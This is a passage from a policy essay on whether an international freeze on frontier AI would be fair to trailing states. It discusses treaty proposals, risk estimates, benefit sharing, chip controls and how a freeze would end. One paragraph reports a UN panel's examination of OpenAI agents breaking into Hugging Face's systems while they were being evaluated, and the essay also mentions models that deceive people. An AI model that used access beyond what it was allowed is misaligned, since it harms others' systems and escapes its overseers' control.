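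Xiang's criticism seems right about Amodei's plan, though it would not apply to the MIRI draft. Ma's prediction has been less accurate. In November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company had slowed down "at a real competitive cost" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). But six weeks is less than a quarter of a six-month lead, so Anthropic's delay did not put American leadership at much risk.

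Eric Xu of Huawei made a different argument in September. He said Chinese developers could not yet perceive the risks that American developers reported and should build faster (Stan, 2026, *'Speed up their pace'*). Huawei sells AI chips, so Xu has a commercial reason to say this. But a trailing state has to take the leader's word for dangers that appear only in the leader's most advanced systems. That seems a better argument for making the leader share its evidence than for everyone building such systems to find out.

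On 2 December Gao Wen, a member of a national committee that advises on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" (International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026)). A senior adviser's view carries more weight than a newspaper commentary, but it is not government policy. Faisal reports that Gao would also restrict systems able to exceed their original design or change their own goals. In his November essay, Amodei likewise asks for speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely, so the two agree on more than the headlines suggest.

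Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, raised the problem that under Gao's approach, companies might not know in advance when a model was about to exceed the boundaries they had set. A rule that restricts only dangerous systems works only if someone can identify them in time, which a limit on training scale doesn't require.

Some Chinese writers have welcomed a slower pace. Gu Yang argued in the state-run Economic Daily on 26 September that slowing down is different from stopping, and that the most advanced models may already exceed people's ability to control them. 华龙网 reprinted the article as *告别野蛮生长，AI降速并非坏事* (2026), roughly "Farewell to wild growth: an AI slowdown is no bad thing". Gu praised foreign companies for slowing down voluntarily and Chinese regulators for tightening stock market rules for robotics companies, but did not call for a treaty. Even the critics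 in Global Times mostly accept that the danger is shared. The experts quoted by Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, say that winning the race would not protect the winner from that danger.

### What other trailing states want

States further behind have mostly asked for more AI. India organised its February 2026 summit in New Delhi around the themes of people, planet and progress (Carnegie India, *For People, Planet, and Progress*, 2026). In the weeks before it, Saran (2026), in *India's AI Moment*, expected the meeting to bring large investments in data centres and argued that India should seek AI for "Sovereignty, Science and Security". Saran runs NatStrat, which had published Waslekar's essay. In January, the chairman of India's National Security Advisory Board gave the closing address at a NatStrat conference that took its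 title from the essay, so Waslekar's ideas may have reached people in government, though this is far from an endorsement.

In July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution that called for helping developing countries build their AI capacity. Singapore's request in November 2026 for "trusted access" to American chips was similar.

China has tried to present itself as the supplier of what these countries want. In July 2026 it led the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. At a conference there that month, President Xi Jinping said that "human wisdom and international consensus" should guide AI (Chen and Gu 2026, *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*). Global Times claims that Chinese open models have been downloaded more than 10 billion times. A country that cannot train its own models may benefit more from a steady supply of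 free ones than from the right to train up to a limit it is far from reaching. A strict limit on training would cut off new models from both China and the United States, so any treaty would have to offer trailing states something in exchange.

### The opposite complaint and the September talks

Many American politicians think a pause would help China. According to Qi, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said on 15 September that the United States would lose its edge if it had a moratorium on AI development. Two days earlier, President Trump had said that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Associated Press, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

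Johnson and the Chinese critics can both be right, because they are talking about different policies. If the United States stopped alone, it would probably lose its lead within months. If it slowed down a little while keeping chips from China, it might prolong its lead. Both complaints are weaker against a verified limit that binds both countries. The MIRI draft sets out such a limit, but neither government has proposed one.

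The American complaint also depends on the lead being very valuable. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never explains how a slight lead in models would produce military domination, which also takes factories, energy and trained people. Trying for an overwhelming lead could itself be dangerous. Bauschard cites FP Analytics, which warned in a 2025 report that Beijing might act against Taiwan or American AI projects before such a lead became permanent. This is speculative, but it implies that widening the lead could make a trailing state less patient just when the leader wants its cooperation.

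Trump and Xi were due to meet on 24 September. Experts interviewed in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown* (Forlini, 2026) did not expect a deal on slowing AI. The visit produced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and some encouragement of further cooperation. Amodei welcomed both in November. The hotline could help address Xu's point about risks that Chinese developers cannot see, if the Americans used it to share what had gone wrong. It does not restrict training in either country, so it does not reduce the American lead.

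### The five tests

The MIRI draft would pass the test of free consent for the United States and China, since neither could force the other to sign, but not for other states if the coalition sanctioned those that refused. Amodei's plan fails the test for China, because American export controls would impose China's part of the slowdown. Waslekar's agreement passes in principle, since poorer countries would propose it and the leading states could decline.

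The MIRI draft sets clear numerical limits for everyone, but the two states that would run it could change them. Amodei's evaluators would make American promises easier to check, but his plan is less fair in that it treats democracies and authoritarian states differently regardless of their safety practices. If the purpose is safety, it would make more sense to distinguish countries by whether they accept outside evaluators, and to let China qualify. Waslekar's procedure is the fairest of the three because it has one ceiling, expert checks and regular reviews.

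Under the MIRI draft, the United States would give up the most growth and China the next most. India would lose less at first, but a limit lasting decades would keep it permanently behind the models others had already trained. Amodei would have American companies accept modest delays and China lose access to chips without compensation. Waslekar would place the whole burden on the leading states, but only once they neared the ceiling.

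How much each proposal would benefit trailing states depends mainly on how likely a catastrophe is, which the next section discusses. The value of Amodei's plan to China also depends on whether it comes with tighter export controls. Under the existing controls, a slower American industry would leave China both safer and closer to the leader than a fast one would. If the slowdown came with much tighter controls, China could easily be worse off. Waslekar's ceiling would do almost nothing for anyone until a company approached it.

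None of the three proposals has come into force, so only their design can show whether their promises would be likely to hold. The MIRI draft would let the United States and China verify each other's compliance independently, but other states would have to trust those two to say when the restrictions could end. Amodei asks China to cooperate with a government that has changed its chip policy several times since 2025. Waslekar's ten-year term would protect trailing states from a permanent limit, but no leading state has promised to honor it.

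## Whether a shared risk of catastrophe justifies keeping the leader ahead

A defender of an unequal freeze can answer the entrenchment objection by pointing to a danger so great that staying behind hardly matters beside it. Baruch argued roughly this about the atomic bomb in 1946. The argument has four premises:

1. An open race carries a serious chance of disaster for everyone.
2. A freeze would reduce that chance.
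3. No less unequal arrangement would reduce it as much.
4. Trailing states would gain more in safety than they lost in standing.

The defender concludes that the freeze is legitimate even though it keeps the leader ahead.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue for the first two premises. They believe that AI development on its present course is likely to end in catastrophe, possibly human extinction. In their judgment, the risk of losing control of AI is low under an internationally coordinated halt, but high if companies carry on as now or if the US government races for dominance. They do not use these judgments to defend an American lead. They also rate the American race as high-risk for war and for locking in a harmful political order, and they rate even the halt, which they prefer, as a middling risk for lock-in.

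### How much a trailing state can afford to lose

The fourth premise is the test of benefit in numerical form. Suppose a trailing state's prospects are worth 100 if it races and no disaster happens, and nothing if one does. Let r be the chance of disaster in a race, f the chance under a freeze, and E what the state loses by staying behind. Racing is then worth 100(1 − r) on average, and the freeze is worth (100 − E)(1 − f). The state gains from the freeze if

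E < 100(r − f) / (1 − f)

| Chance of disaster in a race (r) | Chance under a freeze (f) | Largest loss the state can bear |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 3.1 |
| 10% | 3% | 7.2 |
| 20% | 15% | 5.9 |
| 20% | 5% | 15.8 |
| 50% | 10% | 44.4 |

A trailing state can bear a loss of about 16 per cent of its prospects if a freeze cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20 per cent to 5, but only about 3 per cent if it cuts the risk from 5 per cent to 2. The loss it can bear depends as much on how well the freeze works as on how dangerous the race is. Even a freeze that removes the risk entirely cannot justify a loss greater than the original risk, so somebody who puts that risk at 5 per cent cannot reasonably ask a trailing state to give up a tenth of its prospects.

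The loss E also depends on how long the freeze lasts. If a state's prospects include the next few centuries, being behind for ten years reduces them only slightly, but being behind permanently could reduce them a great deal. E could even be negative for a state that would otherwise fall further behind, as China might in computing power.

E should also include any danger from a leader that nobody can restrain. The experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) each chose the three AI risks that worried them most over the next five years. Centralization of power was the second most common choice, at 23.5 per cent, just behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent. A freeze that fixed one state's lead might therefore reduce some of these risks while increasing another.

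### How the gain is divided

A freeze can pass this test and still be a bad bargain. Take r at 20 per cent, f at 5 per cent and E at 15. The trailing state's prospects rise from 80 to 80.75, a gain of 0.75. If the leader loses nothing by stopping, its prospects rise from 80 to 95, a gain of 15. The leader takes 95 per cent of the joint gain. If it gave the trailing state 7.5 units of its own prospects, each would gain about 7.9 and the world would be just as safe. (This assumes that a unit is worth the same to both.)

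Most people would call it exploitation if a captain demanded a drowning sailor's house in return for rescue, even though the deal would leave the sailor better off. This counts against a defence the leader may give, that nobody can complain about an offer that leaves them better off. The leading state's position is worse than the captain's, because its own programme creates much of the danger.

Suppose the risk would fall from 20 per cent to 8 per cent if the leader alone stopped. If the leader has a duty not to impose such a risk on everyone else, the trailing state should compare the freeze with a risk of 8 per cent, and could then bear a loss of only about 3 per cent. The leader can answer that stopping alone would achieve much less, since Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That is a fair answer to China but a poor one to Brazil,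 which adds almost nothing to the danger and would still have to accept the limit.

### Whether others believe in the danger

AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Their answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, reports that similar questions produced similar medians, though one produced a median of 10 per cent.

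Some recent estimates by individuals are much higher. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the survey question. Nine tenths fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, but the models learned from much of the same human writing, so their agreement adds little evidence.

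All these numbers depend on who is asked and how the question is worded. People who attended a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5 per cent before it started, which probably reflects who chose to come. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers' median date for advanced AI moved by more than 69 years when the question described the milestone differently. Two honest governments could easily choose 5 and 20 per cent, and the formula would then give them opposite answers for any loss between about 3 and 16.

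There is more agreement that the danger exists. In a 2024 statement reproduced in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Chinese and Western scientists warned that losing control of advanced AI could be catastrophic "for all of humanity". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Andrew Yao, a leader of China's AI safety institute, warning of "existential risks" from models that deceive people. It also quotes a September 2026 document from China's main AI standards body saying the possibility of AI development outrunning human control "demands attention and vigilance". MIRI wants a treaty and looked for encouraging statements, so its collection shows that the concern exists in China but not how widespread it is.

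In a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, President Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control", but he also opposed "placing one country's security over that of others" and warned against "new historical injustice in AI" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He thus accepted a version of the first premise and objected in advance to the conclusion. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report with one co-leader from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and one from the University of Cambridge, likewise calls for a global safety system and criticizes export controls for making countries less willing to join one.

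The American government has been less consistent. In September 2026 President Trump called the risks a "hoax", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Two months later he and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). By agreeing to this, Trump accepted one specific danger, but not the claim that the race itself is too dangerous.

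Many other governments have different priorities. Organizers of a UN meeting on AI governance in the summer of 2026 received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that governments were the only group to rank building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. These governments may think the risk is smaller than scientists do, or that staying behind would harm them more. Either way, the first premise has enough support to justify negotiations, but not enough to let a leader decide for others that their losses are worth bearing.

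### Whether the leader can judge the risk

Leading companies know most about their newest systems, but they also have a financial stake in what people conclude about them. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI development. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had confidentially filed to go public three days earlier and released new models five days later. The paper adds that a pause would raise barriers for newcomers and extend Anthropic's advantage.

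The warning may still be true. Anthropic also said that a pause would need leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same verified conditions. Companies that dismiss the danger have commercial motives too, so the sensible response is to look for evidence from people with less at stake.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) provides some. The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members, who come from all regions and serve in a personal capacity. They examined how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating them. The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together outside a laboratory. The panel did not predict a severe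 loss of control, but it also refused to treat that uncertainty as reassurance. (Bengio was not new to the question, having put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent in 2023.)

The formula applies to the leader too, so it can also test the leader's sincerity. A government that believes a freeze would cut the risk from 20 per cent to 5 should be willing to lose up to 16 per cent of its own prospects to get one. If it refuses every limit that would reduce its lead, either it does not believe its own figures or it thinks a more equal freeze would be much less safe.

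Amodei has put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, as Scher and colleagues report. If a freeze removed three quarters of that risk, the leader could lose about 8 to 20 per cent of the value of a future without catastrophe and still break even. Amodei could answer that an authoritarian state taking the lead is one of the disasters to avoid. But China can say the same about American dominance, so this argument is unlikely to persuade the state that has to accept the limit.

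### Exemptions and the weakest link

If one uncontrollable system could harm everyone, it may seem that no trailing state can be exempt. In the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett calls shared benefits with this structure weakest-link goods, because they require every country to succeed. Eradicating a disease is an example, since a single failure "foils the entire effort". By contrast, cuts in greenhouse gases add up wherever they are made, and one country's research can be enough to produce a vaccine for everyone.

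Protection from an uncontrollable AI would be a weakest-link good among the states able to build one, meaning that all of them would be only as safe as the least safe state. This is a strong argument against letting a trailing state grow past the dangerous level, and an equally strong one against exempting the leader. Other dangers may be different. If harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks rises with the total number of capable systems, for example, a treaty could let a small country add some without increasing the harm much.

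Once every other country had eliminated smallpox, the last one had a strong incentive to do the same, because it could then stop vaccinating. With AI, the last state still developing it may gain by continuing after all the others have stopped. Suppose that state's prospects are worth 100 if it stops too. If it thinks continuing carries a 20 per cent chance of disaster, success would have to raise its prospects above 125 to make the gamble worthwhile. If it thinks the chance is 5 per cent, just over 105 is enough. The state that continues is therefore likely to be a capable one with a low estimate of the risk.

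In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, written for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir doubts that any halt would hold. Amir asks, "Would Beijing pause while American firms held a lead?" and argues that nobody can inspect a model as they would a reactor. If that is right, the second premise fails, because f would be hardly lower than r. Barnett and Scher argue, however, that training the most advanced models takes many thousands of specialized chips, which makes large projects fairly visible now, though they concede that this could change.

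Amir's question about Beijing also counts against the third premise. A state that has to stop while it is behind has more reason to cheat than one that stops level with its rival, so a fairer freeze might also be safer. If the inequality of a freeze raised f from 5 per cent to 8, the trailing state could bear a loss of only 13 instead of 16.

### Why the danger does not excuse the leader from paying

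When every country's cooperation is necessary, rich countries have a selfish reason to pay for it. The smallpox campaign received about $98 million in international assistance. By estimates cited in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett 2007), eradication then saved industrial countries about $350 million a year, so they recovered that sum in less than four months. Yet voluntary contributions were "miserly", and the poor countries where smallpox persisted paid two thirds of the cost of eliminating it at home. Barrett concludes that success was not inevitable, even with benefits more than 400 times the costs.

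A leading state may argue against paying on the grounds that stopping is already a sacrifice. This argument is good under a common halt, in which the leader forgoes the most growth, but weak under a freeze that also protects it from being overtaken. The leader may also argue that trailing states benefit too and should contribute. They should, but in the earlier example an equal contribution would leave the leader with nearly all the gain.

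The most serious objection to paying states not to build something dangerous is that it invites others to threaten to build it. The leader could reduce this problem by compensating every state for the safe uses it gives up, so that a poor country would not need to start a frontier project to qualify.

The ozone treaty is only a partial precedent. Barrett explains that industrial countries had more to gain from protecting the ozone layer, partly because it was thinning most near the poles, so it made sense for them to cover poorer countries' extra costs. Human extinction would be equally bad for everyone, so the better reasons for a leader in AI to pay are that it does more to create the danger and that it keeps an advantage when everyone stops.

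### What the danger can justify

A more equal limit than a freeze could be just as safe, depending on the level at which danger begins. Suppose the leader has 100 units and the trailing state has 40. If danger begins at 150, a common ceiling of 100 keeps both states below it. If danger begins at 70, the leader should come down to just below 70, and the trailing state may grow to the same level. A leader that keeps 100 while telling others that 70 is too dangerous for anyone needs a different argument, such as Nye's claim that a few careful owners are safer than many.

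Its defenders' best reply is about warning time. Suppose danger begins at 150 and a state that breaks the agreement grows at its rate from the first section, 1.5-fold a year if it is the leader and 1.8-fold if it is the trailing state.

| Arrangement | Leader's time to reach 150 | Trailing state's time to reach 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze in place (100 and 40) | 12 months | 27 months |
| Common ceiling of 100, once both reach it | 12 months | 8 months |
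| Common ceiling of 80, once both reach it | 19 months | 13 months |

Letting the trailing state catch up to 100 would cut the shortest warning from twelve months to eight, which matters, especially if nobody knows exactly where danger begins. But a common ceiling of 80 would give slightly more warning than the freeze in place. The leader would give up a fifth of its capability and could probably rebuild it faster than it first developed it. Even so, the need for warning is a better reason for a lower ceiling for everyone than for preserving the leader's advantage.

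A freeze in place has the advantage of speed, because governments could agree to stop where they are while still arguing about a ceiling. If a 20 per cent risk is spread evenly over ten years, each year of delay adds about two percentage points. A trailing state could then reasonably accept an unequal halt for a year or two while negotiators work out fairer terms. But it should not settle for a promise to negotiate, as the non-nuclear states' long wait under the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows.

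The argument from catastrophe therefore supports stopping everyone at the dangerous level, and perhaps a short freeze at unequal levels as a step towards that. It does not give the leader a right to stay ahead below the dangerous level.

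## Terms that could make an AI freeze acceptable to trailing states

A freeze that stops every state at the dangerous level still needs the consent of trailing states, and those states want different things. China, which could build what the freeze forbids within months, wants to be the leader's equal and wants an end to the chip controls. The World Internet Conference report objected to those controls and called for a safety system centred on the United Nations.

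Middle powers have some AI capacity of their own. In January 2025, companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were trying to build frontier models, and India has similar ambitions. These countries want chips, room to expand that capacity and a say in the rules.

Most other countries only use AI and have no plans to build advanced models. An expert workshop at Oxford proposed offering them computing credits, models they can download and adapt, datasets in more languages, and shared patents (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries*, 2025).

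### Access to the benefits of AI

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three things a leading state could share. The state could provide the means of developing AI, such as chips, data and training for engineers, which would suit middle powers best. It could make finished systems cheaper or free, which would help countries that only use AI. In early 2025, a month of moderate use of one leading model through its developer's interface cost about $18, or 9 per cent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. Finally, the state could share money earned from AI, for example through a "windfall clause" under which AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits.

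Money is the most flexible of these, because the recipient can spend it on something other than AI. Cheap access to AI does little to help the third of the world's population without reliable internet, and chips are of limited use to a country with few engineers. China has its own models and would gain least from any of these.

Sharing can also increase the danger. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that a trailing state with little capability will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Helping it catch up could therefore lead to the behaviour a freeze is meant to prevent. The safest things to share are finished systems below the dangerous level and methods of making AI safer.

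### Why knowledge may work better than money

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a race between a leader and a laggard. In each period, either can pay to do research, which can produce an ordinary advance or cause an accident that harms both. Eventually, research brings one of them to a breakthrough that ends the race. Under the bargain the paper studies, the laggard does no research, and each time the leader makes a new advance, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both go back to acting without one, which usually means racing.

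The trailing state gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research, and the leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first. Both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting.

Whether the bargain holds depends on the size of the gap. A laggard that is close behind may prefer to race for the chance of winning, while a leader that is far ahead has little to fear from a race and may prefer to keep its discoveries. In one numerical example, the laggard breaks the bargain if it is one advance behind and the leader breaks it if the gap is three or more, so it holds only at a gap of two. Large gaps are less of a problem when accidents are harmful enough that the leader would rather share than have the laggard experiment. A more valuable breakthrough can also help, because the leader has more to lose from a race and will keep sharing at a wider gap.

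Paying the laggard to stop can fail where sharing knowledge would succeed. If the leader pays money and keeps advancing, the gap widens until the laggard is no longer a threat, and the leader can then stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will resume racing just before that point. The leader, expecting that, will stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at every earlier stage, so they never make the deal. A single large payment fails too, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway. These failures are most likely when ordinary advances come quickly but the breakthrough is far off. Sharing technology can avoid them because, as *The IAEA Solution* puts it, sharing preserves "the laggard's threat to resume racing".

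This is a good argument for compensating the laggard with knowledge, but in the model only the laggard stops. The leader carries on and wins, so the entrenchment objection applies. In a mutual freeze, the leader would have no new advances to replace those it handed over, so each one it shared would narrow the gap. The laggard's threat would grow, which would give the leader more reason to keep its word, but racing would also become more tempting for the laggard. Sharing under a mutual freeze therefore needs inspection of both sides, even though Stafford and Trager show that some bargains can survive without it.

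One precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised civil nuclear technology to states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. But there is evidence that countries receiving civil nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, so a bargain of this kind may also encourage what it is meant to prevent.

### Room to catch up

A common ceiling with a catch-up allowance offers China the prospect of equality, which shared benefits cannot. Not every proposal includes China in the allowance. The Continuations blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests that the United States and China agree to limit how much data-centre capacity they add, while other countries could build more to serve their own populations. That would suit India and Brazil, but it would not help China catch up with the United States.

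Unlike the ozone treaty's ten-year delay, the allowance has to stop at the dangerous level, because a single training run beyond it might cause a disaster. Nobody knows exactly where that level is. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares proposals that would start regulating models at thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. One would also ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

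The dangerous level of computing power also falls as algorithms improve. Suppose a developer needs half as much each year to reach a given capability. A ceiling of 80 units that was safe at the start would have to fall to 40 after one year and to 2.5 after five. A trailing state that had been promised room to grow from 40 to 80 would instead have to cut back. It would do better to ask for the same ceiling as the leader, whatever the number is, and for limits on research into better algorithms so that the ceiling falls more slowly.

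Catching up also leaves other states with less warning if one of them breaks the agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates this with an illustrative model in which the follower starts six months behind. The follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. If it had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A state that receives a catch-up allowance should therefore expect more inspectors.

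The allowance by itself would have little value for most middle powers. At the growth rate used in the first section, 1.8-fold a year, a state with 40 units reaches a ceiling of 80 in about 14 months, while a state with 2 units needs more than six years.

### Chip controls and votes

China could not make full use of an allowance if the United States still withheld chips. The United States could license sales to Chinese data centres that accept inspection. American companies would gain customers. Inspectors could probably count imported chips more easily than Chinese-made ones, because the exporter has a record of them. The same licences would help Malaysia and Singapore, which now need American permission for each large purchase.

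If the freeze collapsed, China would keep the chips, and by Gan's figures it might then catch up with the United States in less than half the time. The United States can limit this risk by sending the chips in instalments, each after a successful inspection. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing benefits with a rival is politically harder than sharing them with other countries, but they think a dominant United States might still do it to assure rivals that their basic interests were safe. Amodei's plan keeps the controls, so none of this would be possible under it.

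A vote in the body that runs the freeze would matter most to middle powers. The small council that Scher and colleagues propose would leave them out at first. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes several alternatives. On the International Atomic Energy Agency's 35-country board, 13 countries hold seats because of their nuclear capability and 22 are elected. The American-Russian arms treaties used consensus. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, also uses consensus, and critics accuse Russia of using the rule to block updates to the group's control lists.

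An AI freeze could not work that slowly. Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation to revise computing thresholds as often as every couple of months. One solution would be to let technical staff lower the ceiling immediately, subject to a later vote, but require a vote before anyone could raise it. If the board were built like the atomic agency's and used the ozone fund's rule that each group must agree, raising the ceiling would take 7 of the 13 most capable states and 12 of the 22 elected ones, so neither group could relax the freeze on its own.

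China might object to having one vote among 13 in a group with many American allies. It would probably want a veto over raising the ceiling, so the United States would want one too. The elected states could still stop the two from agreeing between themselves to relax the limits. The leader gives up little by granting votes, so it could easily agree to them. For the same reason, trailing states should not accept votes in place of chips or money.

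### Who is ahead when the freeze ends

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how eight sets of arms and environmental agreements end, including the naval and non-proliferation treaties. None of the agreements states what would show that it had achieved its purpose and could end. Their terms for ending mainly cover members that want to leave early.

Finke then graded seven ways of ending or loosening an AI freeze, and gave the most weight to accuracy, meaning how well each one tracks whether the danger has fallen. Sovereignty, meaning how much freedom each state keeps, came next, followed by verifiability and precedent.

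| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
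| Conditions to be set later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Progress in safety is the most accurate condition for relaxing a freeze, but experts do not yet agree on how much would be enough. Finke therefore recommends a five-year freeze, during which a new organization works out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties cannot agree on them by then, they may extend the freeze by two years or end it. A state could leave earlier because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started building one.

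The proposal is sensible, and a cap of seven years would prevent what happened in 1995, when the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty made its unequal terms permanent. But Finke says little about who would be ahead when the freeze ends. Suppose American and Chinese models are both at the ceiling, but the United States has five times as much computing power. A training run that takes American companies two months would take Chinese companies ten, so the American models would pull ahead within a year. Finke notes that developers who expect the freeze to end could spend the remaining time preparing, and the leader would have the most resources for this. The leader could also reject every proposed condition for relaxing the freeze and wait for the agreement to lapse.

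Trailing states therefore need terms for the period after the freeze. Finke imagines raising the limit gradually, which could protect them if the steps were small enough. If the limit rose 1.5-fold each year, a trailing state able to grow 1.8-fold a year could stay level with the leader. Ending the freeze all at once would favor whichever state had more idle chips.

Five years may also be too long unless the agreement limits the supply of chips as well as training. In Gan's example, both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a state that cheats can reach the frontier sooner and the monitoring needed to deter it costs more. After about 19 months, deterrence costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, little more than half of Finke's five years. The exact timings depend on assumed figures, but the problem would arise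 in any pause that let computing power grow quickly.

Finke writes in the appendix that Japan gave notice to end the naval treaty "at the end of the 24-year period", but Japan gave it in December 1934, less than thirteen years after signing. Finke cites the treaty's relative success as a reason to leave out the right of early withdrawal if no outside state could build frontier AI. But Japan ended the treaty on the earliest date its terms allowed, which suggests that a dissatisfied state will leave as soon as it can.

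### Making sure the benefits arrive

Once a trailing state has stopped developing its AI, its rivals may no longer fear it, and the leader has less reason to deliver what it promised. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal while Iran was still complying, and countries break milder promises too. Only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the United Nations target for foreign aid in 2023, according to Dennis and colleagues. They add that a country that relies on shared AI could be worse off after losing it than if it had never had it.

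One safeguard is to exchange in stages. The trailing state might accept inspection of a fifth of its data centres, receive a fifth of the promised chips, and then open the next fifth of its data centres to inspection. As the Baruch talks showed, staging works less well for secrets. It also leaves the last instalment at risk, so that instalment should be small.

Hardware on the trailing state's own soil is safer for it than computing power rented from abroad, because a cloud provider can reduce or withdraw access whenever it likes. A state that owns its hardware is still partly dependent on others, because chips wear out and need software, and engineers are studying ways to build controls into the chips themselves. If only the leader could operate those controls, it could switch off the trailing state's data centres almost as easily as its own. The trailing state should therefore insist that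 nobody can disable its chips without a joint decision.

For countries that use AI but don't build it, the best guarantee is probably a model they can download. A company can raise the price of an online service, but it cannot recall copies that people already have. Safety experts worry about open models for this same reason, so the leader should release only those well below the dangerous level. Money paid into a fund before the freeze begins would offer similar protection if the donor could not take it back.

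The ozone treaty shields developing countries from immediate penalties if they cannot comply for lack of help, which suggests a further remedy. An AI treaty could set each trailing state an interim limit below the common ceiling, rising by a fixed amount each year, and automatically let the state go straight to the ceiling if a payment or shipment from the leader was more than, say, six months late. The ceiling itself would still apply, because lifting it would endanger everyone, including the state that had been cheated. By defaulting, the leader would lose its remaining advantage early, which would be a real penalty. An independent body would have to rule on defaults, since the leader would deny them and a trailing state might make false claims.

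### A sample package

The formula in the previous section can test whether such terms would be enough. In its low-risk case, a freeze cuts the chance of disaster from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, so a state could lose up to 3.1 per cent of its prospects and be no worse off. Suppose China expects to lose 10 per cent of its prospects from a freeze in place because it thinks it would otherwise catch up. Compensation or better terms would then have to make up about 7 percentage points of that loss.

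If the United States believed the same risk figures, it too could bear a total loss of only 3.1. It would therefore refuse to hand China 7 unless keeping its lead was worth about 4 to it, after subtracting the growth it gave up by stopping. The package needs terms under which the United States loses less than about 44 per cent of what China gains (3.1 / 6.9, before rounding). The values below are guesses that show how this test works. They are in hundredths of each country's prospects and assume that a unit is worth the same to both.

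| Term | Worth to China | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Common ceiling at four fifths of the American level, with room for China to reach it | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Chips for inspected data centres, in instalments | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Shared safety methods and older models | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| A veto for each over raising the ceiling | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Five-year term, one two-year extension, then gradual increases | 2.0 | 0.7 |
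| Total | 7.5 | 2.6 |

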